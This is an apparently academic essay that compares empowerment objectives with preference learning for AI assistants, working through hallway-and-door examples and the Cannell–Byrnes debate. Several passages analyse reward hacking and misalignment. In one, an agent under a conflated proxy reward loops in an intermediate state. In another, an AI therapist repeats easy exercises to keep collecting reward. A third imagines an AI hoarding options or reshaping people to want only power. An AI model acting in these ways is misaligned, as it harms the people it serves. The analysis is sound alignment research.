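All three measures increase with the number of doors, but by different amounts. Going from four doors to eight adds 1 bit of empowerment, half a unit of success, or 0.09 of average reward. The difference matters only when a designer adds the measure to another reward, because the size of each gain then affects what the assistant does.

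An assistant that maximized a person's POWER would already be maximizing expected reward. Unlike an ordinary reward learner, it would never revise $\mathcal{D}$ and would assume that the person acts optimally.

The connection is looser for channel capacity when actions are unreliable. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a person is fully rational, makes a single choice, and could want any one of the final outcomes, their empowerment never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of their summed success rates. With two rooms and a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the wrong one, the success rates sum to 1.8, so the limit is 0.85 bits, while the capacity is 0.53 bits. The capacity can exceed the limit when the model of the person allows for mistakes, because mistakes lower the success rates but leave the capacity unchanged.

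#### The theorem for effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a result about effective empowerment and presents it as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. Its Theorem 3.1 states that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\gamma}(\pi_H,\pi_R)^{1/2}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H).$$

The left side is the square root of the person's effective empowerment. On the right, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward across all the reward functions they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly they favor better actions, and $e$ is about 2.718.

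The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- Reward functions are uniformly distributed. Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, before a shift that makes the average zero.
- The environment is ergodic, which here means that some pair of human and assistant policies gives every state a positive chance of occurring.
- The horizon is long, with $\gamma$ close enough to 1.
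- The person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward they can expect after it.

The proof combines two limits. First, over a long horizon, the influence of a person's actions on distant states cannot exceed the information those actions carry about the person's reward function. Second, a Boltzmann-rational person's actions carry little of this information when little is at stake. If $k$ actions have values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the person's choice is at least $\log k-(\beta/e)^2$, where $\log k$ is the entropy of a completely random choice. The theorem follows because high effective empowerment requires actions that carry information about the reward function, which requires that the person obtain some reward.

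This bound guarantees a minimum reward for a given empowerment, but it doesn't imply that more empowerment brings more reward. With $\beta=10$, raising effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16 raises the guaranteed reward from about 0.05 to 0.11, but the person's actual reward could fall from 0.5 to 0.2 without contradicting the theorem. Low empowerment doesn't imply low reward either. A person who always wants the kitchen and always gets there has no effective empowerment but always succeeds, though the assumption of uniform rewards rules out a population made up of such people.

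The proof assumes that, once the policies are fixed, the distant future does not depend on the present state. That is false when some actions are irreversible, so the theorem leaves out the cases in which Arrow and Fisher's argument gives options the most value. The proof also assumes a uniform distribution, which is a prior over what people want. The paper notes that the proof can work for other distributions, but the objective would then need a correction term that favors the states people are more likely to want. A designer would have to know something about people's preferences to write that term.

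The second step of the critics' argument is therefore exact when choices are reliable and goals are equally likely, but only inequalities support it for unreliable choices and for effective empowerment.

### Learned goals in place of the fixed prior

The empowerment literature itself supports the third step. Ellis and colleagues call empowerment methods "a special case of assistive games", which puts both approaches in the same framework but doesn't prove that they recommend the same actions. An empowerment assistant pursues the same proxy for the person's reward whatever the person does, while an assistant that solves the game updates its estimate of the reward as evidence arrives.

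Ellis and colleagues' training method also resembles preference learning in practice. It takes code that a programmer wrote and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where the designer sets $\eta$. With $\eta=0.32$, the cutoff is 80 percent. Although the method doesn't infer any individual's goal, the language model's predictions come from what other people have written.

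At the end of their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham say it would be natural to explore a "middle ground" between their approach and assistance games. The robot would start out ignorant of people's goals and form beliefs about them by Bayesian updating. An expected value under those beliefs would replace the plain sum over goals. They write that a designer might "interpolate between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant" by adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns.

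They describe the change only in words. Applied to their formula for one person's power, it gives

$$I_h^{b}(s)=\log_2\sum_g b(g)\,C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $C$ and $\zeta$ are the person's capability and the preference for reliable goals, as before. If all $n$ goals are equally likely, every score drops by the same $\log_2 n$ bits and the ranking of situations doesn't change. If the robot is certain of one goal, the score becomes $\zeta\log_2 C$ for that goal alone. A robot helping one person with one decision would then simply choose whatever made that goal most attainable.

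Variable restriction fits the same pattern, because ignoring a feature of the world amounts to assuming that nobody's goal depends on it. Harm filters and deference rules don't fit as well, since they limit what the assistant may do instead of changing how it values options. The reduction therefore applies mainly to the empowerment term and the goals that a designer combines with it.

### What the weight does when the goal is clear

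Goal mixing adds an empowerment term to the learned reward, so its behavior depends on how the two are weighted. Suppose furniture blocks a hallway with four doors, and the person wants door 1 with probability $p$. An assistant can carry them to door 1, which always works but helps only if that is the door they want. It can instead clear the furniture, after which the person reaches whichever door they want with probability 0.8. An assistant that maximizes expected success carries the person when $p$ exceeds 0.8 and otherwise clears the furniture.

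Now add the person's power, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the sum of squared success rates. This is Heitzig and Potham's individual metric with $\zeta=2$ and no discounting. Clearing gives $\log_2(4\times0.8^2)=1.36$ bits. Carrying gives $\log_2 1=0$ bits, since the person can reach only door 1. With empowerment weight $\lambda$, the assistant carries the person only if

$$p>0.8+1.36\lambda.$$

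A weight of 0.05 raises the required probability from 0.80 to 0.87, and a weight of 0.10 raises it to 0.94. Above about 0.147 the requirement exceeds 1, so the assistant won't carry a person even if they are certain to want door 1. That person keeps access to three doors they don't want, but fails to reach door 1 one time in five.

Adding more unwanted doors makes this worse. If clearing opens 16 doors instead of four, it provides 3.36 bits, and a weight of 0.06 is enough to rule out carrying. With 100 doors, 0.034 is enough. So even when the person's goal is certain, the assistant's behavior depends on how many irrelevant doors the building has.

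The threshold also varies with the measure. Clearing gives the person a 0.8 chance of reaching the door they want, but their channel capacity depends on where they end up if they fail. If they stay in the hallway, the capacity is 1.6 bits and the assistant stops carrying at a weight of 0.125. If they end up behind a random wrong door, the capacity is 0.96 bits and the threshold is 0.21.

A supporter of the fixed weight could reply that the person might change their mind, but that possibility makes the probability that they will still want door 1 less than 1, and a reward learner should include this in $p$. The supporter could also raise the serious objection that the assistant may be wrong to feel certain, but this concerns the quality of the assistant's beliefs, not what it should do if they are correct.

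#### A weight that shrinks with certainty

The obvious remedy is to follow *Constructive Alignment* and let the weight fall with confidence. Suppose it is proportional to the chance that door 1 is wrong, so $\lambda=\lambda_0(1-p)$. The assistant now carries the person when

$$p>0.8+1.36\lambda_0(1-p).$$

For any $\lambda_0$, this is true once $p$ is close enough to 1. With $\lambda_0=0.5$, the assistant carries when $p$ exceeds 0.88.

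A reward learner can follow the same rule. Suppose it assigns a reward of 1 to a successful arrival, 0 to a failure to get anywhere, and $-c$ to a delivery to the wrong door. Carrying then has an expected reward of $p-c(1-p)$, which exceeds the 0.8 from clearing when $p>0.8+c(1-p)$. If $c=1.36\lambda_0$, the two inequalities are identical. The hybrid with $\lambda_0=0.5$ therefore behaves like a reward learner that penalizes a wrong delivery about two-thirds as much as it rewards a correct one. People could tell a designer whether that ratio matches their preferences, but few could say how many units of reward a bit is worth.

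A hybrid that gives options a fixed weight overvalues them when the assistant knows the goal. A weight that falls to zero as the assistant becomes certain of the goal avoids this, but makes the hybrid behave like a reward learner with a particular penalty for mistakes.

#### The belief-weighted metric in the same hallway

Heitzig and Potham's middle ground has no separate weight, so it avoids the dilemma in this form. With $\zeta=1$, the robot carries the person when $p$ exceeds 0.8, the same threshold as under expected success. With their preferred $\zeta=2$, carrying scores $\log_2 p$ and clearing scores $\log_2 0.64$, so the robot carries the person when $p$ exceeds 0.64.

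At $p=0.7$ the robot therefore takes the person to door 1, although clearing the way would succeed more often. The exponent lowers the person's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.64 but is not applied to the robot's own uncertainty about the goal. So a parameter meant to favor reliable power makes the robot take over more readily than a plain reward learner would.

The unlearning rate can have the opposite effect. Suppose the robot moves a share $u$ of its probability back to an equal split among the four doors before every decision. The probability of door 1 can then never exceed $1-0.75u$, however strong the evidence for it. If $u$ is above 0.48, this maximum is below 0.64 and the robot always clears the way. Like a fixed weight, a high unlearning rate protects options against any amount of evidence. But it is also an assumption that people abandon a goal and pick a new one at random about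 that often, which a designer can check against how people behave.

### Options treated as ends

Most people want options so that they can use some of them later, but a fixed empowerment term rewards the options themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this kind of mistake can be in a learned reward. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and chose vegetables for her health.

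To make the distinction precise, Marklund and colleagues compare the reward of a state with its value, which includes the rewards that a person can expect afterward. A proxy reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it has the form

$$\hat r=(1-\kappa)\,r+\kappa V_{*},$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_{*}$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\kappa$ is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1.

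Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0 per step, the intermediate state gives $-1$, and the goal state gives $M$. An agent trying to leave the common state reaches the intermediate state with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

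Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5. The agent can now collect 5 per step by staying there, compared with about 1.03 for completing cycles, so it stays forever. The person then loses 1 per step, the worst result possible in this environment. A small degree of conflation, $\kappa=0.021$ with these numbers, is enough to have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, the agent ends up in the intermediate state forever once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

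They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. A hallway with open doors can meet both conditions. Suppose an assistant decides when to take a person from a hallway with eight doors into the room they want, which they will then never leave. Arriving is worth 1, and each step in the hallway gives them 3 bits, worth $3\lambda$. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the hallway forever is worth $300\lambda$, so waiting is better than arriving if $\lambda$ is above $1/300$. A single-decision example such as the four doors doesn't show this problem because it counts the bits only once.

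The incentive would be weaker if the person could leave the room again and the measure used a long horizon, because they would then have almost as many options inside the room as in the hallway. It would also be weaker if the measure predicted the assistant's own future actions, as Heitzig and Potham's does, because doors that the assistant will never let the person use would then add nothing. The danger is greatest when the goals are irreversible and the bonus assumes that the assistant will later cooperate.

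The theorem's mechanism carries over to empowerment. A bonus that repeats for as long as the agent holds back eventually outweighs a goal that is rewarded only once. The theorem itself doesn't cover empowerment, since the number of options in a state differs from the state's value for the person's true goal. It also applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings.

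#### The same mistake in reward learning

This objection applies to preference learning too. Annotators who compare short clips of behavior often judge them by what will happen next. In Van Roy's example, a robot should reach a treasure. Under a standard reward model, annotators should rate two clips equally if both end before the treasure, but real annotators prefer the clip in which the robot moves toward the treasure.

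Marklund and colleagues show that if annotators compare single steps from the same starting state and take the future fully into account, the standard method learns each state's value, up to a constant, and treats it as reward. This result assumes unlimited data that connects all the states through such comparisons. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward always stays in the intermediate state if $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $M$ is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

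They point to an experiment in which an agent learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with resisting a compulsion for about a minute and builds toward longer periods. If the learned reward favors each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

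A standard reward learner can learn a bonus for options in the same way. If annotators prefer clips that end in a clear hallway to clips that end in a blocked one, the reward model may learn to reward a clear hallway in itself. An empowerment term would then reward the same options a second time.

The critics' argument therefore depends on a reward learner that separates ends from means. Van Roy describes a choice model that does this by scoring each clip as the reward earned during it plus the value of its final state, and learning the two functions separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause the worst outcome.

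### Where the reduction is inexact

An assistant that maximizes expected success ranks actions only by the overall chance that a person gets what they want. Several features of empowerment measures make them depend on other things too, so no prior over goals makes them equivalent to expected success.

Channel capacity, for example, can rank two environments differently from expected success. Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, and a person is equally likely to want either one. In one version, they get stuck in the corridor 30 percent of the time and otherwise reach the room they want. In the other, they end up in the wrong room 10 percent of the time. Expected success is higher in the second version (0.9 versus 0.7), but channel capacity is higher in the first (0.70 bits versus 0.53). If the corridor itself also counts as a possible goal, the second version still has the higher total success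 rate, 1.8 compared with 1.7.

The difference arises because an observer who sees a person stuck in the corridor knows that their action failed, while one who sees them in the wrong room assumes they chose it. Capacity measures how well the person could send messages through their actions, which matters little to someone trying to reach the kitchen.

The logarithm causes a different discrepancy when an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose the person's goal is equally likely to be any of 16. One action gives them access to all 16 half the time and to only one the other half. Another gives them access to four for certain. The person can reach their goal 53 percent of the time with the first action and 25 percent with the second. But both actions give an average empowerment of 2 bits, so an assistant that maximizes average empowerment is indifferent between them.

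Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is even more cautious. For a single person at a single moment, with $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, it ranks a guarantee of two options above the same gamble, so the assistant gives up a 53 percent chance of success for a 12.5 percent chance. A reward learner could imitate this caution only if its reward depended on how many options the person had along the way, as well as on whether they reached their goal.

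An exponent $\zeta$ above 1 also breaks the equivalence. With $\zeta=2$, being able to attain each of four goals half the time counts the same as always being able to attain one of them and never the other three. If the person is equally likely to have any of the four goals, they succeed half the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. Heitzig and Potham compare the formula to "non-expected" utility theories, particularly rank-dependent utility, which replaces a probability with a transformed one such as $p^{\zeta}$.

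They regard the preference for reliability as part of what power means, since a person who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. If that is right, their metric captures something that expected success misses. But in each of these cases, the assistant accepts a lower chance that the person will get what they want, or is indifferent to the loss. Anyone defending a hybrid on these grounds has to explain why the person should accept that lower chance too.

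## The case that hybrids are safer when the goal model is wrong

An assistant can only estimate the chance that a person gets what they want, and it maximizes that estimate using its own beliefs about their goal, which may be wrong. Defenders of hybrid designs can therefore accept that uncertainty about the goal makes it valuable to keep options open, but doubt that a preference learner will be uncertain enough. A learner that is too sure of one goal gives up options that the person still needs.

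In the example of the kitchen and the study, watching one step before acting was worth 35 percentage points to an assistant that thought both rooms equally likely. Suppose instead that it starts out 90 percent sure of the kitchen. A step to the right is eight times as likely from someone going to the study, but seeing one would lower the assistant's confidence in the kitchen only to about 53 percent. The kitchen would remain its best guess whatever the person did, so the assistant concludes that watching is worth nothing and carries the person there at once. The same happens at any starting confidence above about 89 percent. If the person is in fact equally likely to want either room, the assistant loses all 35 points and cannot detect the loss from its own calculation.

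### How an assistant becomes too sure

The true goal may be missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. In the earlier model, a step to the left is 4.5 times as likely from someone going to the kitchen as from someone going to the study. Someone going to a bathroom beyond the kitchen also steps left. After two such steps the odds are about 20 to 1, so an assistant that considers only the kitchen and the study, and started with them equally likely, is 95 percent sure of the kitchen. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) attributes this failure to the fact that even learners that track their uncertainty estimate only which hypothesis is correct, not whether any of them is. In the paper's example, a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's objective includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from people.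 Because the push also brings the arm closer to the table, the robot wrongly learns to keep it low.

Goals also change. Suppose an assistant has correctly identified a person's goal, and the person has a 5 percent chance each minute of dropping it for another. If the assistant assumes the goal stays the same, it will still be right after ten minutes only about 60 percent of the time.

A deeper difficulty is that behavior may not reveal the goal at all. Heitzig and Potham give this as a reason not to estimate people's actual goals, and cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), those three consider a person who chooses better actions more often, in the Boltzmann-rational way described earlier. Even if an observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ exactly, every reward function of the form

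$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

explains it equally well. Here $\alpha$ measures how random the person's choices are, and $v$ can be any function of the state. All these reward functions recommend the same behavior in the environment where the observer watched the person. They can disagree in a different environment, and an assistant that moves furniture creates one. But Cao and colleagues also prove that observing the person in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, so this ambiguity is a reason to collect more varied evidence.

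*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers an observer who doesn't know how people turn goals into actions. Such an observer can't work out what people want just by collecting more evidence. Someone who always walks to the kitchen may want the kitchen and choose well, want the study and reliably choose badly, or have no preference and follow a habit. Each explanation fits every observation. The paper shows that preferring simpler explanations doesn't single out the true one either, so the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

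This result rules out learning goals from behavior alone, but most preference learners also assume that people are usually competent, and many ask questions. The danger is that the assistant will treat the assumption of competence as certain even when it is wrong for a particular person in a particular place.

### What a structural model avoids

Defenders of hybrids want to rely on knowledge that is easier to get right. Heitzig and Potham base their metric mostly on which actions are available, what they lead to and how people's actions interact. They expect that drawing the possible goals from general data will also reduce the risk from wrong models of an individual's goals. In 2025 they suggested that softly maximizing such a metric might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly.

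An assistant can calculate channel capacity, one measure of empowerment, without any model of the person's psychology. To calculate effective empowerment, another measure, it needs only the person's observed behavior and doesn't have to separate their goals from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't prevent either calculation.

Heitzig and Potham's metric still requires a model of how a person would act on each possible goal, which is part of what their result shows to be unobtainable. Suppose the hallway to the kitchen and the study is clear. A person who walks to whichever room they want has 1 bit of power. If they go to the same room out of habit, whatever they want, they have 0 bits. If they reliably choose the wrong room, they can attain neither goal. An assistant cannot tell which of these is true by watching someone who has only ever gone to the kitchen.

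Leaving out the human model also causes problems. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that some short sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation of channel capacity counts that money as ours, even though nobody could work out what to type. A commenter on the essay imagines an AI giving a person a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box selects among 1,024 fates, the person's channel capacity is 10 bits, but they have no idea which action leads to which fate. Heitzig and Potham's metric, with $\zeta=2$, gives the same person $-10$ bits because it models them as choosing blindly.

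A structural model removes one source of error, the assistant's belief about a person's current goal. The assistant may still be wrong about what people understand and how well they choose. Measures that avoid those questions can reward giving people useless influence.

### Four doors and an overconfident assistant

The hallway with four doors shows how much protection an empowerment term can give. Carrying the person to door 1 always gets them there, while clearing the furniture gives them an 0.8 probability of reaching whichever door they want. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent confident that the person wants door 1, but is right only 60 percent of the time when it is that confident.

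An assistant that maximizes expected success carries the person, because its confidence in their goal is 0.95 and clearing the way has a success probability of only 0.8. Carrying actually succeeds 60 percent of the time. A hybrid with empowerment weight $\lambda$ carries the person only if its confidence exceeds $0.8+1.36\lambda$. Any weight between 0.111 and 0.147 puts that threshold between 0.95 and 1, so the hybrid clears the way and succeeds 80 percent of the time. It still carries a person when it is certain of their goal.

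When the assistant's confidence is justified and it is right 95 percent of the time, clearing the way loses 15 percentage points, compared with the 20 it gains in the overconfident case. If an assistant meets both kinds of situation and can't tell them apart, the hybrid does better only if more than about 43 percent are the overconfident kind. The protection also depends on the assistant reporting some doubt. If an overconfident assistant reports 100 percent certainty, any weight that makes it clear the way will also make it do so when its certainty is justified.

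Critics can reply that correcting the assistant's belief gives the same protection. The unlearning step described earlier, which moves a share $u$ of the assistant's probability back to an equal split among the four doors, reduces its confidence in door 1 from 0.95 to $0.95-0.70u$. With any share between 21.4 and 26.7 percent, the assistant clears the way if it was 95 percent confident before unlearning and carries if it was certain, as the hybrid does.

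This correction is also less sensitive to irrelevant doors. With 16 doors, the suitable range for $u$ shifts to between 16.9 and 21.3 percent, while the range for $\lambda$ falls by more than half, to between 0.045 and 0.060. A developer can also check $u$ against the assistant's record, but might find that an equal split is too crude. Lowering 95 percent confidence to the true 60 percent requires setting $u$ to one half, which would cap the assistant's confidence at 62.5 percent and stop it from ever carrying anyone. Fitting a separate correction to each level of confidence would avoid that.

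Another reply is to keep the belief unchanged and plan more cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this when many reward functions are possible, such as choosing the action with the best worst case. In the hallway, an assistant following that rule clears the way as long as any other door remains possible. A milder rule scores each action by its average success over the least favorable tenth of the assistant's probability. At 95 percent confidence in door 1, other doors make up half of that tenth, so carrying scores 0.5 and clearing scores 0.8. Under this rule, the assistant carries only when its confidence exceeds 98 percent, however many doors there are.

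### A door missing from the goal list

These corrections add uncertainty only among the goals on the list. Suppose the person wants to reach a fifth door in the hallway, but the goal list contains only the first four. The assistant can either clear the furniture from the four listed doors, so that the person can reach each of them with probability 0.8, or clear it from all five, so that the person can reach each with probability 0.79.

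A preference learner with the short list has no reason to accept that small loss of reliability, but a hybrid that gives the person's power a weight of 0.12 does if its state description includes the room behind door 5. Freeing that door then raises the person's power from 1.36 bits to 1.64, a gain worth about 0.034, which outweighs the 0.01 lost in expected success.

If the state description leaves out that room, the gain disappears. In the hybrid's calculation, unblocking door 5 then only makes the other four doors slightly less reliable, which lowers power from 1.36 bits to 1.32, so the hybrid leaves door 5 blocked.

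The table compares the hybrid with the preference learners, again at 95 percent confidence in door 1. The second column gives the number of doors in the state description for the hybrid, and in the list of goals for a preference learner. The hybrid's list of goals always has four goals. A preference learner with five goals on its list spreads the remaining 5 percent equally over the other doors.

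| Assistant | Doors represented | What it does | Success if the person wants door 5 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Maximizes expected success | 4 | Carries to door 1 | 0 |
| Maximizes expected success | 5 | Carries to door 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid with a weight of 0.12 | 4 | Frees four doors | 0 |
| Hybrid with a weight of 0.12 | 5 | Frees five doors | 0.79 |
| Replaces 24% of its belief with an equal split | 4 | Frees four doors | 0 |
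| Replaces 24% of its belief with an equal split | 5 | Frees five doors | 0.79 |
| Averages over the worst tenth | 4 | Frees four doors | 0 |
| Averages over the worst tenth | 5 | Frees five doors | 0.79 |

Every design carries the person when it is certain about door 1. Only designs that represent door 5 can help someone who wants it, and of these, the hybrid does no better than a preference learner that allows for its own overconfidence.

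Defenders can still argue that, in practice, hybrids rely less on the designer to list every goal. A robot that maps a building to find its way around will record the fifth door whether or not anyone thought of it as a goal. A hybrid uses that map automatically, while the designer of a preference learner has to remember to make every place on it a candidate goal. Heitzig and Potham require each state in the model to belong to at least one possible goal. They call this condition very weak, and it is, because a single goal of being in any of the five rooms would satisfy it for all of them without giving the assistant a reason to free the fifth door. The condition also can't cover a state that the model lacks. If the person wants somewhere quiet and the map doesn't record noise, neither approach can help except by accident.

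### Preference learners that allow for a missing goal

A preference learner can also include the possibility that none of its hypotheses is right. Bobu and colleagues do this for robots that learn from physical corrections. Their method compares the force a person used with the smallest force that would have changed the robot's known features in the same way. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, or mostly sideways, they were probably trying to change something else. The measure is

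$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^{*}\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^{*}$ is the most efficient one, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. For an arm with seven joints, a push with a squared effort of 10 scores 3.5 if the most efficient push would have taken 9, but only 0.44 if it would have taken 2.

The robot converts this score into a probability that the correction is relevant to the features it knows. The robot learns as usual if the correction is certain to be relevant and leaves its objective unchanged if the correction is certain to be irrelevant. To test the score, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct an arm carrying a cup. Each person tried to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these trials, but the experimenters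 later calculated what it would have inferred if it had known only some of these features. Relevant corrections scored significantly higher than irrelevant ones. The irrelevant corrections still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have drawn false conclusions from them. In a separate user study, the method reduced unintended learning.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to learning from demonstrations. In both versions, the robot can detect a missing goal only if the person's behavior looks inefficient for every goal in its model. For example, if the model includes the kitchen but not the bathroom beyond it, someone going to the bathroom looks like they are going to the kitchen until they pass the kitchen door.

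Detecting that the goal model is wrong also doesn't tell the assistant what to do next. Suppose the assistant in the four-door hallway is 95 percent sure of door 1 if the goal is on its list, but gives probability $q$ to the goal not being on the list. Carrying the person to door 1 would not help someone with an unlisted goal. If the assistant assumes that clearing the way wouldn't help them either, it still carries the person, however large $q$ is. If it assumes that clearing the way helps with unlisted goals as often as with listed ones, it clears the way once $q$ exceeds about 16 percent. The assistant therefore needs an estimate of how useful each action is for unlisted goals. An empowerment measure is one way to supply that estimate, but a preference learner that used one would be a hybrid.

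Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address errors made by the designer. Their robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that a designer with true reward weights $w^{*}$ would write down weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)]\big).$$

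$\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\xi$ is the path a robot would take there if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ describes the features of that path. $\beta$ is larger when the designer is assumed to be more skilled. The robot treats two possible true reward functions as equally likely if they would have favored the same behavior in training, even if they favor different behavior elsewhere.

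In the test environment, Lavaland, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off grass. She tests it on maps without lava, so her reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it. Inverse reward design treats the value of lava as uncertain because training gave no evidence about it, and a risk-averse planner then avoids it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also test versions in which the designer never builds a lava detector and the robot works from raw observations. They report that the method substantially outperforms taking the reward literally.

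This is strong evidence that a reward learner doesn't have to rely on its specification outside familiar conditions. But a risk-averse robot avoids any new kind of terrain, which is right if the terrain is lava and wrong if the person wants to cross it. An empowerment term instead gives the robot a reason to open the way, which would help with the fifth door but be dangerous at a cliff. We can't say which response is safer in general without some information about whether unfamiliar things are more likely to be useful or dangerous.

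### Empowerment for the long term, learned values for the short term

Cannell applies the case for empowerment to highly capable AI systems. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. He infers that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to serve them over the long term, because it can simply empower people. In the discussion below his essay, he writes the claim roughly as follows, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor:

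$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} f\Big(\sum_t\gamma^tP(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_t\gamma^tV(w_t)\Big).$$

$V$ is how much a person values the world $w_t$ at time $t$, $P$ is their power in it, and $f$ turns an objective into a plan. As the future matters more, planning for the person's power, $f(P)$, should lead to nearly the same actions as planning for their values, $f(V)$.

Cannell also argues that because human values drift and errors in predicting them compound, an AI that represented this uncertainty accurately would have a very broad distribution over what people will eventually want. He holds that maximizing empowerment is equivalent to serving that distribution. He concedes that the approximation fails over short periods, because people sometimes want to use up resources they have. He therefore proposes a hybrid in which learned values cover the short term and empowerment covers the rest. He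 expects short-term values to be much easier to learn.

The convergence claim is stronger than the results behind it. Turner and colleagues prove that many reward functions favor states with more options, but not that the resulting plans coincide. The claim can also fail no matter how patient the person is. In the earlier example of a hallway with eight rooms that nobody can leave once inside, a patient person should enter one, but a plan that maximizes their power at every step keeps them in the hallway.

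Byrnes's main objection, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), is that people want power partly to get other things, such as beauty, friendship and fun. An AI that always wants people to have more power later never wants them to "cash in" that power, and has a reason to stop them from wanting to. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's essay, compares values to rivers that all run to the same ocean. Whatever a person wanted at the start, an AI that cares only about their power would like to turn them into someone who wants nothing else.

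Cannell replies that empowerment today serves a person's values at a later time, so the objective must separate the two in time. For example, an AI could maximize people's empowerment as of 2048 and give no weight to how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a stable goal like this would avoid the problem he raised. It would also solve the case of the eight rooms, since the assistant would keep the doors open until the chosen date and then let the person go in. But someone has to choose the date, and Cannell suggests replacing it with a continuous schedule that uses a learned discount rate and learned short-term values.

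Another commenter doubts that such a schedule is easy to set, because the assistant would protect only immediate options if the horizon were too short and would never let people spend their money if it were too long. The commenter also mentions people who give up control on purpose, such as tourists who take a submarine into the deep ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell answers that most such spending converts one kind of power into another. The submarine trip, for example, also yields knowledge and a story to tell friends. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception.

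The hardest case in the discussion is a person who, after a very long life, decides to die. Cannell thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, and counts it in empowerment's favor that it would lead an AI to do the same. Another participant points out that several countries permit euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice. An argument about convergence cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about which values the AI should converge on.

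Byrnes also expects strong optimization to separate power from the things that usually accompany it. A system of automatically enforced contracts might coordinate people better than trust and friendship do, and an AI that maximized human power might then remove those feelings. To prevent this, Cannell relies on the learned short-term values, a conservative definition of the humanity that the AI empowers, and control over the discount schedule. All three involve judgments about what matters in human life, and the last two shape the long-term part of the objective, which was supposed to work without such judgments.

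Byrnes suspects that if the additions to empowerment are good enough, the empowerment term becomes unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish could work out that they need power to do so. Cannell's proposal therefore requires learned values that are accurate enough to stop an AI from hoarding power on people's behalf, but too inaccurate to guide it over the long term, even when the AI allows for its own uncertainty.

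## What experiments comparing the two approaches have found

None of the experiments discussed here directly tests Byrnes's suspicion that the empowerment term becomes unnecessary once the learned values are good enough. That would require comparing a hybrid with an equally well-tuned preference learner that accounts for its own uncertainty when planning. Most of the experiments compare pure empowerment with a simple form of goal inference, or with an assistant that doesn't estimate goals at all. They do show how goal inference fails in practice and what an empowerment bonus can add to training.

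### Goal lists that are wrong or too long

In an early comparison from 2020, Du and colleagues simulated a person on a small grid who walks straight toward a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant can move the blocks one space at a time, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one setup the person starts in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other the person starts in the center with a block on each side. Each setup had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

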